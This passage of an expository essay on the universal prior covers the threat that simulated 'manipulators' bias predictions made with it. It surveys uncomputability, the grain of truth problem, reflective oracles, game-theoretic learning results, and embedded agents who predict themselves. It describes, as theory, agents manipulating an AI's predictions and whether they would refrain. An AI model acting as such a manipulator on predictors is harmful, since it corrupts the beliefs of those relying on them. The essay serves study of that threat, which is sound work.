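An agent that refrains from manipulation because it expects others to do the same needs beliefs about the other agents, including what they believe about it. The universal prior in its ordinary form can't provide these beliefs, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute the prior. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world in which an agent uses the exact prior. If all agents used it, no agent's prior would contain a true description of the others.

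### Why no program can compute the prior

Suppose some program could compute the prior's predictions. Someone could then write a contrarian program that always outputs whichever next bit the prior gives the lower probability. If this program is 500 bits long, the total surprise of its output can never exceed 500 bits, because the program is one of the prior's hypotheses and the error bound from the first section applies. But the prior gives each output bit a probability of at most one half, so each bit adds at least 1 bit of surprise. The total therefore exceeds 500 by the 501st output bit, which contradicts the bound, so no program can compute the prior's predictions.

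Estimates with a known margin of error are impossible for the same reason. If a program could estimate every prediction to within 0.1, the contrarian could always choose a next bit with a probability of 0.6 or less. Each bit would add at least about 0.74 bits of surprise, so the total surprise would pass 500 bits by the 679th bit.

A program can only approximate the universal prior from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds up the weights of those whose output begins with the data. The sum rises towards the right value, but an agent can never tell how close the sum is, because a program that has not yet output the data may still do so later.

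### Approximations inside approximations

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the limits on what manipulators can simulate undermine the case for manipulation. Manipulators live inside a program, so they can simulate only users who have an approximation of the prior. People who design an approximation for practical use will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe before it outputs anything relevant is slow. So although manipulators can influence the exact prior, they cannot simulate anyone who uses it, and the practical approximations they can study give their world hardly any weight.

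The manipulators' simulation may also have to contain itself. If a target's approximation runs the manipulators' program, then manipulators who simulate the target must simulate a copy of themselves, which simulates another target, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it because the computer must also simulate stars and planets irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose each world can use a thousandth of its steps to simulate the world inside it. If the outermost world runs for $10^{30}$ steps, the eleventh layer runs for one. Long before that, some agent has to replace the calculation with a guess, and the agents in the layer outside have to rely on it. Nostalgebraist adds that the simulation may not reach the moment when the target reads the manipulators' output until that moment is already in the manipulators' own past.

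The total error along this chain depends on how much of its inherited error each layer passes on. Suppose that each layer adds a new error of 1% and passes on half of the error it inherits. The total then never exceeds 2%. But if each layer doubles the error it inherits, the total is 63% after six layers and over 100% after seven. Nostalgebraist suspects that the errors grow, as in the second case, and compares the problem to the flow of air around a wing. A very thin layer of air at the surface behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. An idealised theory in which manipulators know the exact prior could fail in a similar way.

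One commenter replied that manipulators need only predict what the prior's user will decide, which doesn't require computing the prior. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end either, but it can still play well by looking some moves ahead and pretending that both sides move at random after that. Errors about the later moves evidently do little harm in chess. Another commenter imagined several people who each receive different measurements of the same pyramid and have to find its volume. Someone who is good at geometry can work out which of the others have enough information, and what they will answer, without imagining their thoughts.

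This works for the pyramid because its volume doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. A target's decision may depend on predictions, because targets and manipulators each want to respond to the other's choice. If both sides learn of a prediction, their responses can make it false. To model each other, they need predictions that remain true after everyone has taken them into account.

### The grain of truth problem

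Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, learns from their moves, and always does what is best according to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight, however little, to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face.

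*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the set. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. If we add tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. Adding that reply too changes what the players should believe, which can change their best replies again.

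The set of all computable strategies has the same defect. A player who starts from the universal prior over computable opponents needs the prior's predictions to find its best reply. No program can compute those predictions, and no program can compute the player's resulting strategy either. The player therefore expects opponents less powerful than itself, which is wrong if they reason the same way.

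### An oracle that can flip a coin

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which escapes this regress. An oracle is an imaginary machine that programs can consult. This one answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs a 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. That program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own behaviour. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$ exactly, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

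This is enough to handle contrarians. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output a 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs a 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were less than one half, the program would output a 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and $q$ would be 1. If $q$ were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and $q$ would be 0. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent. The program then outputs a 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer yes or no with equal probability.

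To see why one oracle can do this for all programs at once, imagine a table that lists, for every possible query, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The table determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers are right, which gives a new table. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table that agrees with the new one. In the contrarian's case, the right value of $q$ jumps from 1 to 0 as the value in the table passes one half, and a jump could leave no fixed point. But because the oracle may randomise, every value from 0 to 1 counts as right when the table's value is exactly one half, including one half. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a suitable table exists. Theorems of this kind also show that games have Nash equilibria when players may randomise.

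The original proof gives no method for finding such a table. Leike and colleagues give a search that approximates one in stages. At stage $k$, it assigns answers to the first $k$ queries, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, runs the programs for $k$ steps, and checks the answers against what the programs have done so far. If the answers fail the check, the search backtracks and tries others. Stage 10, for example, covers ten queries with a precision of 1/1,024. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have, so programs can approximate a reflective oracle but can't compute one.

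Now let every hypothesis be a program that can consult the oracle, and give shorter programs more weight as before. With the oracle's help, a program can work out the predictions of this new prior, and it can also choose the best action. Suppose that one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs a 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.6$$

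and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. The answer is yes, so it takes the first action. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may choose at random.

This prior therefore describes any agent who starts from it, which solves the grain of truth problem. It also covers every computable strategy. But it isn't the universal prior of Christiano's original argument, because its hypotheses can do things that no ordinary program can.

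### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each tries to simulate the other before choosing, neither ever moves.

Suppose instead that both players consult the same reflective oracle, and let $b$ be the probability that the second player shows heads. If $b$ is more than one half, the first player's best reply is always heads. The second player's best reply to that is always tails, which makes $b$ zero, a contradiction. If $b$ is less than one half, the first player always shows tails, so the second always shows heads and $b$ is 1, also a contradiction. So $b$ must be exactly one half, and by the same reasoning the first player also shows heads half the time. Heads and tails are then equally good for both players, the oracle flips a fair coin for each, and each wins half the time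 even though each knows the other's strategy perfectly.

A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's objection thought that manipulators might end up in the same position. If they consult an oracle about a prior that already includes their message, the only consistent message may be random noise, which wouldn't influence anyone. Another participant replied that most situations constrain the outcome more than matching pennies does. If manipulators have $2^{100}$ possible actions and only two are fixed points, a target who knows this has learned 99 of the 100 bits. The first participant doubted that this helps when the message depends on the oracle's answer. Both agreed that the question needs a formal model, which none of the participants had.

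Manipulators and targets would both save resources if manipulation and filtering stopped together, so they aren't in a pure contest like matching pennies. But their incentives can form the same kind of cycle as in that game, and in an earlier example this cycle settled into a mixture with a manipulated share of 10%. A reflective oracle would let them all hold accurate beliefs about this mixture, and nobody would then have a reason to leave it.

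### Learning to play

In matching pennies, the players knew each other's strategies from the start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) covers players who have to learn them. The players know the rules of a repeated game and see every move. Each starts from the oracle version of the prior, treats the others' strategies as independent of one another and of its own, and always plays a best reply. The paper proves that, with probability 1, they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player with fixed beliefs never needs to randomise.

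Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a result. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that learning fails in games like matching pennies if a small random number changes each payoff. Two moves then almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player never randomizes, and an opponent who learned to predict the player's moves could exploit them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set of strategies is countable, so it cannot accommodate changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also outputs predictions for programs that run forever without an output, and these predictions can be set to give two moves exactly the same value, which convergence requires.

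If the players don't know what game they are playing, even a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern, but each has a prior that makes it almost certain that it will get no more rewards if it changes what it does, so it never tries and never finds out that it is wrong.

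Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. The random choices make the player try things it would otherwise avoid. If all players do this in any computable game, then for any small margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply approaches 1 over time. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it becomes almost certain that no player could gain more than 0.01 by switching strategies. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist.

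These results transfer poorly to the universal prior. They describe what happens after many rounds in which players receive rewards and can learn from them. Manipulators in another world never find out whether a target believed them, and the target may face only one critical prediction. A manipulator that explored by Thompson sampling would also sometimes manipulate because it had sampled a hypothesis under which manipulation is worthwhile, and in the running example, one agent in a thousand doing so is enough to ruin the prior.

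Another theorem by Leike and colleagues doesn't require learning, so it holds even if the players meet only once. It shows that every computable game has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', and that agents with a reflective oracle can compute one. But everyone refraining from manipulation isn't a Nash equilibrium when the prize is 10,000 times the cost. In that case, the theorem's equilibrium must involve either manipulation or filters that deter it.

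Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, players may not reach it. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two players who use Thompson sampling in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

### Agents who also predict themselves

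The players in these theorems learn nothing about others from their own decisions, so the theorems leave out the reasoning behind superrational restraint. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes that reasoning. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything they observe. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and that universe may contain another agent running a similar program. An agent that is about to cooperate then has evidence that similar agents will cooperate too.

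Meulemans and colleagues propose a predictor called the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles, and prove that it exists. It covers all computable universes and can also reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Their agents, which use this predictor, are the closest formal counterpart to a population in which everyone uses the universal prior and knows that others do, though here too the prior has been changed to cover universes that contain its users.

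They work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who don't know that they are identical. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that each initially gives to facing a copy of itself. Let $m_k$ be the share of all strategies, by weight, that would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. Two copies both defect $k$ times with probability $m_k$, while two unrelated agents do so with probability $m_k^2$, which is smaller. Every round of mutual defection therefore makes it more likely that the other player is a copy. In their example, the agents begin to cooperate, and continue forever, as soon as

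$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1 + m_k}$$

which is the moment when a copy becomes more likely than not.

Suppose a fifth of all strategies, by weight, would defect forever. If $\alpha$ is 1/4, the agents start to cooperate once $m_k$ falls below 1/3, as it eventually must. If $\alpha$ is 1/10, $m_k$ would have to fall below 1/9. But it never falls below 1/5, so the agents defect forever, even though they are identical and would both be better off cooperating.

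The result thus depends on how large $\alpha$ is. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours a large value, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But there are many possible different agents and only one exact copy. Suppose it takes 3 bits to specify "add another agent like the first". This gives the copy 1/8 of the weight of a universe in which the second agent is unspecified, while all the different agents together could have nearly the full weight. Then $\alpha$ could be as low as 1/9, and the agents would cooperate only after $m_k$ had fallen below 1/8. "Always defect" is one of the shortest strategies, and it could have a weight of more than 1/8 by itself.

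Agents in separate universes have the additional problem that they share no history to learn from. Before the first round $m_0$ is 1, so by the same rule an agent cooperates immediately only if $\alpha$ is more than one half. It has to believe from the start that the others are probably copies, because it will never see a series of matching moves that could persuade it.

Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium for such agents, the embedded equilibrium. An agent in a Nash equilibrium assumes that the others' strategies would stay the same if it acted differently, whereas an agent in an embedded equilibrium consults an agreed distribution that describes how the others' behaviour depends on its own. If two players always make the same move under this distribution, mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium. If their choices are independent, the ordinary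 Nash equilibria qualify instead. Repeated play leads to an approximate embedded equilibrium if all players see one another's moves and share a prior that contains a grain of truth and rules out no action.

Universal restraint can be an equilibrium in this sense even when manipulation takes few resources. For example, the perfectly correlated agents in the previous section refrain because they are targets too. But the definition takes the agreed distribution as given. If choices are independent under that distribution, universal restraint is no longer an equilibrium whenever the prize is large enough.

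### More than one consistent answer

A contrarian program leaves the oracle only one consistent answer, but a conformist program allows several. The conformist queries the oracle on whether the conformist itself outputs a 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs a 1 if the answer is yes and a 0 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs a 1, so the answer is right. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs a 0, and the answer is again right. Answering with a fair coin flip is also consistent. All three satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle, which gives no reason to prefer one of them.

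Agents who refrain from manipulation only because they expect others to refrain are also conformists. Suppose each of them asks the oracle whether the others will probably refrain, and manipulates if the answer is no. Then "everyone refrains" and "everyone manipulates" are both consistent. The existence proof shows only that some reflective oracle exists. The step-by-step search finds one that depends on the order in which it tries the possibilities, and that order is unrelated to whether the outcome is good for anybody.

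Agents who use different reflective oracles may not understand one another at all. If one agent's oracle predicts restraint and another's predicts manipulation, each agent has consistent beliefs, but at least one of them is wrong. The theorems avoid this by assuming that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. Manipulators and targets in different universes have never been in contact, so they would have to arrive at the same oracle independently.
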